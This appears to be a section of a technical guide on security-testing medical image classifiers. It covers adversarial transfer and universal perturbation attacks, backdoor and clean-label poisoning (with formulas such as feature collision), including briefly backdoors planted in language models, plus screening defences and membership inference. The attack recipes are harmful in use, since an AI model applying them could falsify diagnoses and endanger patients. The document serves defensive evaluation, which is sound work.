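*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) showed that outsiders can use a few trial images to identify the public network a classifier started from, if the developer used that network as a frozen feature extractor.

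The last layer of such a classifier multiplies the features by weights and adds a constant for each class. For each candidate network, the researchers made an image that drove all of that network's features close to zero. If the classifier was built on that network, its scores for the image were little more than the constants, which were nearly equal across the classes. Otherwise, the scores were as uneven as usual. The researchers measured the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal.

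They tried seven candidates on seven classifiers. The coefficient was below 0.06 for every correct match and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The method also distinguished two versions of Inception-v3 that Google had released at different times. However, each classifier had at least 17 classes. With only two classes, as in a diagnostic classifier that separates ill from healthy, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5, so the values for correct and wrong candidates cannot differ as much. The method also needs the score for every class, and it failed on classifiers whose developers had retrained more than the last layer.

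An attacker who knows the frozen network can alter an image until its features resemble those of an image from another class. The last layer receives only the features, so it tends to assign both images to the same class, whatever its weights. The researchers tested this attack on four non-medical tasks. The table shows the share of attacks that produced the wrong class the attacker chose, and the share that produced any wrong class.

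| Task | Frozen layers | Chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | All but the last | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | All but the last | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | First 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | None | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack got weaker as the developer retrained more of the network. The tasks also differed in other ways, including how much the attacker could alter an image, so the amount of retraining may not explain the whole difference. The iris classifier was so sensitive to noise that its 100% in the last column means little.

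The attack in *Headless Horseman* (2020) uses the feature extractor without the final layer. It lowered the accuracy of a classifier of everyday pictures by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* likewise describes an attack that needs only the public pretrained network.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also ran an ordinary white-box attack on the pretrained network and tried the altered images on the adapted classifiers, but fewer than 0.3% worked. An ordinary attack changes which of its original categories the pretrained network chooses, and the adapted classifiers have different categories. A tester who attacks only the unmodified ImageNet network could therefore see a low success rate and wrongly conclude that the medical classifier is secure. The attack has to target the network's features, or the surrogate has to be trained on the medical task first.

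Full fine-tuning is not a general defence either. It stopped most of the feature-matching attacks on flowers, but the pretrained networks in Bortsova's study had also continued training on medical images, and attacks built on surrogates trained for the same diagnosis still fooled them.

### Making the target harder to imitate

Bortsova and colleagues draw design advice from their results. It is meant for systems whose users have a motive to manipulate the output and could alter the input without anyone noticing. They advise developers of such systems to

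- keep the architecture, the starting weights and the details of the training data confidential
- rely less on public training data
- consider a customised architecture, or training from scratch, if accuracy does not suffer much

They advise against keeping the evaluation methods or the description of the test data secret, because secrecy would make it harder to ensure the system is safe. They also recommend these measures only as a supplement to explicit defences.

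Developers with small datasets will find it hard to follow the advice to train from scratch. In the eye experiment, doing so would have removed nearly all the attacks' transferability, but also most of the classifier's usefulness. The loss of usefulness was much smaller on the chest and lymph node images, but the attacks on those were weak anyway. Choosing a less common pretrained network has a smaller downside, and many of these developers already train on their hospital's own images.

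A buyer needs much of the confidential information to check for leakage and shortcuts, but a developer can share it privately with a reviewer. Confidentiality is also weak protection for a frozen extractor, because an outsider may be able to use a few dozen trial images to identify the pretrained model it came from.

### One pattern that works on most images

The attacks described so far require calculating a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a pattern that an attacker can prepare once and add to any image. Someone who controls the software between a scanner and a classifier could add it to every scan.

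In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) made such patterns for seven ImageNet architectures that they had fine-tuned on skin photographs with seven diagnoses, Kermany's retinal scans with four, and Kermany's chest X-rays of children with two. Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images in random order. For each image, it calculates a small harmful change, adds it to the pattern and keeps the total within a size limit.

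The limit was a percentage of the average image's overall intensity. It was 4% for skin photographs and chest X-rays, a typical change per pixel of roughly seven grey levels in the photographs and five in the X-rays. For retinal scans, which are darker, it was 6%, or about three grey levels. The researchers judged the patterns almost imperceptible.

A follow-up study, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022), replaced the medical training images with 100,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet. For Inception-v3, the table shows the share of test images whose predicted class changed. The random patterns are from the first study.

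| | Skin photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images used to train the classifier | 7,000 | 7,840 | 1,800 |
| Random pattern | 14% | 1% | 2% |
| Pattern made from medical images | 92% | 70% | 82% |
| Pattern made from ImageNet photographs | about 80% | about 60% | about 50% |

The ImageNet pattern for retinal scans was 8%, a third larger than the medical pattern, so the gap between the two methods is wider for these scans than it appears in the table.

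The most dangerous result was for chest X-rays, where the pattern made the classifier label most images normal. Only about 50% of the answers changed, because half of the test images were normal already, but nearly all of those changes were missed cases of pneumonia. A universal pattern tends to push images towards one or two classes. The ImageNet pattern pushed most skin photographs towards melanoma.

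An attacker can also choose which class the model predicts. Patterns made from ImageNet photographs led Inception-v3 to label 97% of skin images as melanoma and 99% of retinal scans as showing abnormal blood vessels. Success varied by architecture, and the same method led another network, VGG16, to label only about 10% of images as melanoma, no better than a random pattern.

### The attacker in these studies still has the weights

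Minagi's attacker has no medical images but has the classifier's weights, which are needed to compute its gradients. The study shows that keeping patients' images private does not protect a classifier whose weights are public. It does not show that an attacker with neither the images nor the weights could succeed.

Minagi and colleagues reply that developers often publish their weights, as the makers of COVID-Net did, and that an attacker might estimate the weights of a classifier adapted from a well-known network. Publication is a real problem. Their study did not test whether an attacker could estimate the weights, and Hirano's results give some reason for doubt. When Hirano's team tried patterns made on Inception-v3 against other architectures, the patterns changed an average of about 45% of answers on skin photographs, but only about 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. The retinal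 result is hardly better than random noise. These tests did not cover the more worrying case of a surrogate that shares the target's architecture and pretrained weights.

Training from scratch gave partial protection. Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 from random weights for six times as many epochs and doubled the maximum size of the patterns. Patterns made from ImageNet photographs then changed 50% of the answers on skin photographs and 22% on chest X-rays, both well below the earlier results despite the larger patterns. On retinal scans they changed 75%, the same share as patterns made from medical images. Because the maximum size had doubled, it is unclear from this result whether training from scratch helped with retinal scans.

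Training from scratch lowered accuracy by 8.5 points for skin photographs and by almost nothing for the other two image types. This is a better trade-off than with Bortsova's eye classifier, even though the chest X-ray classifier had fewer training images. However, the researchers divided the images at random, so leakage may have inflated the measured accuracy of both versions of the classifier. Because the loss varies, a developer has to measure it by training from scratch on the images in question.

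### Attacks on medical foundation models

When many hospitals build classifiers on the same medical foundation model, one attack may work on all of them. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven foundation models for microscope slides. They used each as a frozen feature extractor, a common design for small datasets, to sort patches of bowel tissue into nine classes.

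A single universal pattern, made using only the model UNI2-h, cut the accuracy of the classifier built on that model to 12%, about the level of guessing. The program that made the pattern changed the features of the images as much as possible, without aiming for a particular wrong diagnosis. The pattern also lowered accuracy on all six models not used to make it, for example from 97% to 26% on Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% on Prov-GigaPath. On patches from a different collection of tumours, accuracy fell by about 20%.

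These patterns transferred far better than Hirano's. One likely reason is that the attack disrupts general features, which models trained on similar slides may share, rather than the boundary between particular diagnoses. While making the pattern, the team also hid random parts of the images and switched off random parts of the model, which kept the pattern from depending on details specific to UNI2-h. Without these steps, the pattern did more harm to UNI2-h and less to the other models. Making the pattern on several models in turn spread the damage more evenly.

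Keeping the choice of foundation model secret does little to protect this kind of classifier, since an attacker who guesses wrong can still do serious damage. The results do not cover classifiers whose developers fine-tuned the foundation model.

Attacks also transfer to models that answer questions about medical images in words. *When Background Matters* (2026) attacked several of these, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model whose weights are not public. On a scale from 0 to 1, its success score on Gemini was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for earlier methods. Its score on InternVL, a model with public weights, was 0.67. Closed models are harder to attack this way, but the attacks can still succeed. *BAPLe++* (2026) investigates whether backdoors can also transfer from one medical foundation model to another.

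### Problems in recent comparisons

Most studies of transferability report only the share of attacks that succeed. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that testers should also report how much an attack changes the image and how visible the change is. They tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and epsilon. Attacks built on one network and tested on another, unseen network succeeded on average 91% to 93% of the time between transformers, a newer type of network, and 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Success was almost unrelated to the size of the change. When epsilon grew sixteenfold, success between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

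The recommendation is sound, but these results are weak evidence for it. The networks kept their ImageNet weights and were never trained on medical images, so they could not diagnose anything even before the attack. The study counted any wrong answer after the attack as a success, and such networks would give mostly wrong answers anyway. That probably explains why epsilon hardly mattered. In Bortsova's experiments, which used networks that could do the task, raising epsilon from 0.01 to 0.06 reduced the AUC for eye images under a transferred PGD attack from 0.72 to 0.34.

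Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, trained their networks on medical images, including a set of 3,662 retinal photographs. They attacked only the diseased area of each image and report an average success rate of 90% on the retinal photographs. But the paper gives the permitted change in intensity as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. If intensities run from 0 to 1, these limits are about 3 and 25 grey levels. The attack would be a serious threat at the smaller limit, but someone might well notice the change at the larger one.

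The choice of surrogate also affected Bortsova and colleagues' results. On the retinal photographs, average success was 93% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 86% with DenseNet. But they found that neither architecture was consistently better, so a tester should try several.

### Running the test

Changing one difference between the surrogate and the target at a time shows the reviewer which of the attacker's limitations protects the classifier. If the two differ in every respect and the attack fails, the reviewer cannot tell whether the private training images or an unusual architecture protected the classifier. This matters because the images will stay private, but the supplier may replace the architecture next year.

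| Surrogate | Starting weights | Training images | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest copy | Same | Same | Same |
| Other weights | Different | Same | Same |
| Other images | Same | From another hospital or a public collection | Same |
| Other architecture | Pretrained on the same photographs | Same | Different |
| Nothing shared | Different | From another hospital or a public collection | Different |

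The reviewer makes the closest copy by repeating the developer's training with a new random last layer and a new order of images. The surrogate with different starting weights can begin from random weights or from a version of the same architecture pretrained in another way. A model with a new architecture cannot use the developer's starting weights, so the reviewer uses one pretrained on the same photographs.

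Each surrogate must first do well on unaltered images, and the attack must fool the surrogate itself. Otherwise a failure on the target shows only that the surrogate or the attack was poor. With a few hundred training images, results can vary a lot between training runs, so the reviewer should train each surrogate at least three times. Attacking several surrogates at once by combining their gradients is also worthwhile. This was the most transferable method in Curl's study, although the study's flaws make this weak evidence.

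The reviewer should use several values of epsilon, as in a white-box test, and shuffle each set of changes across the pixels as a control. Bortsova and colleagues judged for themselves whether the changes were visible by comparing original and altered images side by side. They recommend a blinded test with medical experts for a firmer answer.

Evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity at the clinic's threshold for both altered and unaltered images. How they count successes depends on the attacker. If the attacker can submit many images and see the target's answers, they can try every surrogate, so an attack on an image counts as successful if any surrogate's version fools the target. An attacker with only one attempt has to choose a surrogate in advance, so reporting each surrogate's success rate separately is fairer.

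If the classifier is a frozen public network with a new last layer, the reviewer should also test an attack on that network's features, which requires no surrogate training. If the threat model includes someone who could alter every image before it reaches the classifier, the reviewer should also compare universal patterns with random patterns of the same size. One set of universal patterns should be made from medical images and another from everyday photographs.

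## Checking for poisoned training images

The attacks described so far alter images given to a classifier that has already been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training images, so the developer unknowingly trains a faulty classifier.

Image classifiers face two main kinds of poisoning. A backdoor makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen diagnosis whenever an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. Clean-label poisoning uses images that look normal and have correct labels, and its best-known form changes the diagnosis of one particular image. Neither lowers accuracy much on ordinary test images, so high test accuracy is no evidence that the training data were clean.

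### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them all the same label. Each pixel of the marked image x′ is

x′ = x × (1 − m) + r × m

where x is the original image, r is the trigger, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The mark then predicts the label perfectly, so the network learns it much as it would learn an accidental shortcut. Later, the attacker adds the same mark to any image that should receive the chosen diagnosis.

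Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, tried this on the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, which has labels for 14 diseases. They put a small square of black pixels on 40% of the training images and relabelled those images as showing only one disease. They trained DenseNet-121 four times. The table gives the average results for a 3 × 3 mark in the middle of the image, in the epochs with the highest and lowest values.

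| Measure | Highest epoch | Lowest epoch |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the attacker's labels, marked images | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC for the true diagnoses, unmarked images | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| AUC for the true diagnoses, marked images | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Marked images given the attacker's disease with at least 90% probability | 99.8% | 67.4% |

The paper's main figures, an AUC of 1.00 on marked images and 0.85 on clean ones, are each the highest value from any epoch. A developer keeps only one version of the network, so reporting the highest values can make an attack look more reliable than it is. With a 60% probability threshold, even the control without a trigger appeared to succeed on 57% of images in its best epoch. The choice of epoch makes little difference for the 3 × 3 mark, because the AUC on marked images was 1.00 even in the worst epoch. It matters more for a single-pixel mark, which succeeded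 every time in its best epoch but much less often in its worst.

A developer would have seen nothing wrong in the ordinary test results, because the network trained without marks also had a highest AUC of 0.85. The highest AUC was still 0.85 when 1% of the test images carried the mark.

Marking 40% of the images is the least realistic part of the experiment, because in a collection this large it means marking tens of thousands of X-rays. Anyone who counted the labels would also notice that at least 40% of the training images were labeled with the same disease and no other.

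Poisoning a smaller share of the training images can work. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of 5% to 20% of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits or clothing. The trained models gave marked images the attacker's label in 97% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 points, and usually by less than one, whereas giving 20% of the images random wrong labels and no mark lowered one model's accuracy by seven points. Random mislabeling is therefore easier to detect from test results than a backdoor. The models were simple ones rather than neural networks, and the images were only 28 pixels wide, so the same square would be much less prominent on a medical image.

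### Backdoors in downloaded weights

A developer who starts from public weights can inherit a backdoor even if none of the medical images are poisoned. Suppose a tampered network gives almost the same features to every image with a certain mark. All the marked images will then get the same diagnosis, whatever last layer the developer trains, although an attacker who doesn't know that layer can't be sure which diagnosis it will be.

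Freezing the network leaves such a fault unchanged. Fine-tuning might weaken it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor in a language model. However, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in pretrained image networks that fine-tuning activates. A developer therefore needs to test both the downloaded network and the finished classifier.

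Files other than the model's weights can also carry a backdoor. Some medical foundation models classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each diagnosis. Developers adapt these models by adjusting a few numbers, called a prompt, placed before the name of each diagnosis. Prompts are small and easy to share, and *BAPLe++* considers an attacker who publishes one trained together with an almost invisible trigger. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, such triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the foundation model was unchanged.

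The new study moved poisoned prompts between four medical models, using six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. The backdoors often still worked after the move, but how well they worked depended on the dataset and on which model the prompt came from. Checking that the foundation model's weights match the publisher's original is worth doing because it shows whether someone altered them after publication, but it would not detect this attack.

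### One poisoned image can be enough for a frozen network

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not need to change any labels or alter the image that the clinic will later classify. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, developed a method called feature collision. The attacker chooses a target image t to be misclassified and a base image b from the class it should be mistaken for. The poisoned image p is the image x that minimises

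‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features the pretrained network calculates from x, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared differences. The first term makes the features of x resemble those of the target, the second keeps x looking like the base image, and β sets the balance between the two.

For example, the target could be a photograph of a melanoma and the base a photograph of a harmless mole. The poisoned image still looks like the harmless mole, so a dermatologist correctly labels it harmless. However, its features at the last layer are nearly the same as the melanoma's. Training moves the boundary between the classes until the poisoned image is on the harmless side, so the melanoma ends up there too.

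Shafahi's team used Inception-v3 as a frozen feature extractor to distinguish dogs from fish, with 900 training photographs of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test photograph as the target and one poisoned image added to the training set. They report that it succeeded every time. The classifier's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while its overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel to two of the 255 grey levels.

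They attribute the perfect result to the last layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801). This reasoning is sound for two classes. Each example gives one equation, in which the weighted sum of its features must equal the score its label requires. When there are more weights than equations, a solution normally exists whatever the labels are. The last layer can therefore fit the poisoned image exactly, even though its features resemble those of the other class. The target image is then given the same label as the poisoned image because their features are so similar.

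For more classes, the paper multiplies the number of weights by the number of classes. But each example must then also produce a correct score for every class, so the guarantee still ends at about 2,048 examples. A larger training set is not necessarily safe. In a test with three classes and 2,700 clean photographs, the attack still worked on all 100 targets. If a developer uses a frozen Inception-v3 with a few hundred to two thousand images, the last layer can fit almost any single image. With 4,000 images, that guarantee no longer applies, but the classifier may still be vulnerable.

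Stopping training early would probably not help much. The poisoned image rotated the boundary by an average of 23 degrees, and most of the rotation happened in the first epoch.

### Retraining the whole network

The same method failed with one poisoned image when Shafahi's team retrained every layer of a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny everyday pictures in ten classes. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned image's features matched its own class again, while the target image's features stayed where they were.

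To overcome this, the researchers made about 50 poisoned images from different base images and added a faint copy of the target to each, at 30% opacity. These made a network mistake a bird for a dog about 60% of the time. In another test, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of those the network had been least sure about. If medical classifiers behave the same way, patients with unusual-looking disease would be the easiest targets. The faint copies are hard to see in pictures 32 pixels wide, but a radiologist might well notice them in a full-sized scan.

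Later methods, such as gradient matching, work better against full training. In gradient matching, the attacker designs the poisoned images so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on the target with the wrong label. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, each changed by at most eight grey levels. The attack succeeded for 15 of 20 targets against a network trained from scratch. The attacker knew the network's architecture and training procedure but not its weights. Full retraining therefore protects against a single poisoned image much better than against several hundred.

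### How fragile the attacks are

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, argued that published success rates for poisoning attacks depended on convenient experimental choices. They first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, where the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. They then changed one condition at a time. The success rate of feature collision, one of the four attacks, fell from 92% to 51% when they randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as most developers do. When they mirrored the target image, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time.

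The mirroring result limits what an attacker could do in a clinic, because the attacker needs almost exactly the image that the classifier will later receive. Someone who plans to submit a photograph they already have could meet that condition, but probably not someone who wants a patient's next scan to be misread, because no two scans are identical.

The team then built a common benchmark whose setup closely resembles training a classifier on a small dataset. It combines a frozen network, pretrained on one image collection, with 2,500 training images from another, 25 of them poisoned. No pixel in a poisoned image changes by more than eight grey levels. The table gives the attacks' success rates over 100 trials, first when the attacker has the developer's frozen network and then when the attacker has a different one.

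| Attack | Same network | Different network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% |

The two polytope attacks surround the target with several poisoned images, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs. Because the last layer is linear, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisoned images' scores. In a two-class task, if the classifier labels all the poisoned images healthy, it must also label the target healthy. Bullseye polytope arranges the poisoned images so that the target is near their centre, which makes the attack more tolerant of error.

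Schwarzschild and colleagues were right that most of these attacks are fragile, but the attack behind the 85% figure is a serious exception. A developer who freezes a public network gives the attacker the access this attack needs. Keeping the choice of network secret would help a great deal, but only if outsiders could not identify the network from trial images.

The experiments by Shafahi, Schwarzschild and Han all used everyday pictures. Medical images of one type resemble one another more closely than dogs resemble fish, which might make collisions easier to create. This is a guess, and testing it would require running the same benchmark on medical images.

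### Whether a few hundred images are always enough

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi et al., 2026) makes the much stronger claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can plant a backdoor in a healthcare AI system "regardless of total dataset size". The paper applies earlier research to hypothetical hospital scenarios and reports no new attacks.

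Three of the five studies cited for the claim are about language models: Wan and colleagues', Rando and Tramèr's, and Souly's. The other two are BadNets, an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, and a 2018 study on planting trojans in neural networks. At least one row in the paper's table of evidence can't come from its stated source, because it cites the 2018 study for results on vision transformers, a type of network introduced in 2020.

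Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but only for text. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while planting 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models that had already been trained, using different amounts of clean data.

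Backdoor experiments on images give less consistent results.

| Experiment | Training images | Poisoned images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusager, visible mark and changed labels | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 97% to 100% |
| Han and colleagues, four clean-label backdoors | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 90% to 94% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, two clean-label backdoors, frozen network | 2,500 | 25 (1%) | 5% to 10% |
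| Schwarzschild and colleagues, the same two, trained from scratch | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 1% to 3% |

A few hundred poisoned images in a collection of 50,000 can therefore be enough for an attack to succeed, but the same number can also fail, depending on the method. None of these experiments tested a backdoor with less than 1% of the images poisoned, so we can't infer from them whether 250 images in a million would work. Schwarzschild's team also kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the dataset's size, and found no consistent trend. This is a good reason not to judge an attack by percentage alone, but it doesn't show that a fixed number of poisoned images always works.

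Theory suggests that the share does matter for image classifiers. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a share π of the images in one class. For small shares, the necessary strength α follows

- α ∝ π^(−1/2) when the network's features are fixed
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) when the network learns its features during training

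If a dataset grows from 10,000 images to a million and the attacker still poisons 250, the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100. The trigger then has to be ten times stronger with fixed features, and about three times stronger with learned ones. The exact result is for a very simple model, but experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 also found that weaker triggers worked on networks with learned features. Seddik and Seddik consider this consistent with the findings on language models. The result explains why adding clean data protects less than people might expect, but it still predicts some protection.

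The theory also suggests that freezing the network makes a backdoor harder to plant through the training images, but allows a single clean-label poison image to change the diagnosis of a chosen target.

### What 250 images mean in a small dataset

Abtahi's paper describes a hypothetical radiology classifier trained on a million images, 250 of which (0.025%) are poisoned. In a dataset of a thousand images, 250 would be 25%. The table shows how the chance of finding at least one poisoned image in a random sample of 100 depends on dataset size.

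| Training images | Share poisoned if 250 are | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| 108,312 (Kermany's full set) | 0.23% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 4,000 (Kermany's limited set) | 6.25% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 25% | almost 100% |

An attacker could hide 250 poisoned images among one hospital's contributions to a very large collection, but would have to be one of the main suppliers or labellers to get that many into a set of a thousand. The claim that a few hundred images are enough to poison a classifier is therefore much more worrying for large datasets than for small ones. For a small dataset, attacks that need only one image or a few dozen are a greater risk than attacks that need hundreds.

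Someone with a small dataset can also look at every image. At ten seconds each, a thousand images take less than three hours, while a million would take more than a year of full-time work. If the attacker changed labels, a doctor who relabels the images without seeing the old labels has a good chance of noticing, since up to a quarter of the old labels would be wrong.

Visual inspection is much less useful when the labels are correct. A 3 × 3 mark covers only 9 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and clean-label changes can be even fainter. Han's paper cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels were altered but whose labels were unchanged. This was close to chance, so an annotator's suspicion gave almost no information about whether an image was poisoned.

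### Screening the training images

The easiest checks use the dataset's records. A reviewer should list who supplied and labelled each image, and count how often each diagnosis appears for each person or institution. A contributor whose images nearly all have one label deserves a closer look. Averaging the images in each class can reveal a mark that is always in the same place, but not one whose position varies. In Nwadike's experiment, randomly placed marks worked almost as well as central ones.

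The next step is to compare each image with its nearest neighbours, using a network's features. Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours. This suits feature collision well, because the poisoned image has one class's label and another class's features. The method doesn't need any verified clean images. Han's team tested it against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching at three perturbation sizes. After deep k-NN removed the flagged images, no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time, although bullseye polytope had previously succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. On medical images, the method would probably also flag borderline and mislabelled cases, which are worth checking anyway.

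Other methods compare the dataset with a set of images verified as clean. According to Han's paper, two earlier methods need 100 verified images, several need 1,000, and one normally uses a fifth of the training set. A developer with only 1,000 images would have to verify all of them to use the methods that need 1,000. The verification also has to be almost perfect. For one of the two methods that need 100 images, a single poisoned image among them made the results worse than guessing.

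The *SAGE* method needs only 22 verified images for a task with ten classes: two clean ones from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. It measures how similar each training image is to all 22 and calculates

poison score = Σ e^(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σ e^(τsⱼ)

where sⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ, fixed in advance, controls how much more the closest images count. *SAGE* removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

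Against the three attacks without a trigger, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and no attack then succeeded more than 5% of the time. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were harmless. When the clean images were sampled at random instead of evenly across the classes, the number of harmless images it removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

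Screening worked less well against backdoors. Four clean-label backdoors succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without screening and 13% to 46% of the time after it. Activation clustering, which needs no verified images, reduced the success rate of one of these backdoors to 4% but left the other three at 89% or more.

The main obstacle to using *SAGE* is that it requires two confirmed poisoned images, which a developer who only wants reassurance that a dataset is clean won't have. The method is more useful after an incident, when investigators have found a few poisoned images and need to find the rest. Han's team also trained its feature extractor on everyday pictures, so a hospital would probably need to train another one on medical images and test it by planting poisoned images.

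### Screening the finished classifier

A buyer often can't see the training images. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the classifier's output probabilities and about 32 clean images. The images can come from the buyer's own hospital, where whoever poisoned the training data is unlikely to have tampered with them.

The test searches for a trigger. For each diagnosis, a program adds a random mark to all the clean images and scores the mark by how strongly the classifier then favours that diagnosis. It then slightly changes the mark's shape, colour or position, and keeps the change if the score rises. At first it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor mark. If, after about 10,000 steps, the mark makes the classifier give nearly every image the same diagnosis, this suggests a backdoor.

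Counting the images that change diagnosis would guide this search badly, because a small improvement to the mark usually changes none of them. The program therefore uses a smoother score, the average over the images of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability of the chosen diagnosis minus the highest probability of any other, and λ sets how closely the score follows a simple count. The search takes about a minute per class on a graphics processor.

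The method separated backdoored from clean networks almost perfectly in tests on thousands of networks trained on digits, traffic signs and everyday pictures. Its weakest result was an AUC of 0.9, for marks on handwritten digits. Some of those marks were large enough to turn one digit into another, so the search also found "triggers" in clean networks.

False alarms could be a bigger problem with medical classifiers. Adversarial patches like those of Finlayson and colleagues fool classifiers that have no backdoor, and a search that allows large marks could find similar patches. The reviewer should limit the size of the mark and run the same search on a comparable classifier trained from trusted weights and images. Only a clear difference between the two results is evidence of a planted backdoor.

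Comparing scores with those from clean networks also helps in choosing the cut-off. Popovic and colleagues mention 95% as a standard threshold. For one kind of nearly invisible trigger, the best marks the search found had average scores as low as 59% on backdoored networks and at most 16% on clean ones. A 95% cut-off would have missed many of those backdoors, even though the two groups were easy to tell apart.

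The search finds only the kinds of trigger specified in advance, such as patches, faint overlays and slight distortions. It can't detect clean-label poisoning of a single target, because that attack has no trigger.

Saliency maps can help once someone suspects a particular image. In Nwadike's example, the map highlighted the lungs when the X-ray had no mark and the mark when it had one, and maps from a middle layer located the mark more precisely. The example used only one X-ray, and a reviewer needs a marked image to see the effect. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, suggest a way to find out which maps to trust. They deliberately plant triggers in a COVID-19 X-ray classifier and measure how well each type of map locates them.

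The table compares what the main screening methods need.

| Method | What it examines | Verified clean images | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | Training images | None | Relies on correct labels |
| *SAGE* | Training images | 20 for ten classes | Also needs two confirmed poisoned images |
| Neural Cleanse, an earlier trigger search | Finished classifier | 1,000 | Needs access to the weights |
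| *DeBackdoor* | Finished classifier | About 32 | Finds only known types of trigger |

If one patient's diagnosis is in dispute and the classifier uses a frozen network, the developer can look for a poisoned image by retraining only the last layer, which takes minutes at most. The developer divides the training images into ten parts and trains ten versions, leaving out a different part each time. If nine versions confidently give the disputed diagnosis and the tenth confidently gives another, the developer has reason to closely inspect the images left out of the tenth. This would work best against a single poisoned image, because several could be spread across all ten parts.

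## Testing whether the model reveals whose images trained it

A trained classifier can reveal information about its training images. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's image uses the classifier's outputs to infer whether that image was in the training set. The attack reveals only membership and does not reconstruct images, but membership can itself be private. Small datasets are a particular concern because the attack tends to work better on them, and because they often cover patients with one disease at one hospital, so membership can reveal a person's diagnosis.

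### What membership can give away

According to Georg Kaissis, quoted in the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the classifier, the person's record, and computers running models for the same type of data. The record could come from a data breach.

Someone who has a scan can often see the disease in it, so learning that a record was in the training data reveals most when the record looks unremarkable. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Knowing that the model was trained on someone's blood test reveals that the person has cancer, which the test itself does not show. Knolle also describes a hypothetical patient who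 recovered from cancer years ago and pays higher insurance premiums because the insurer has learned that a tumour model was trained on their data.

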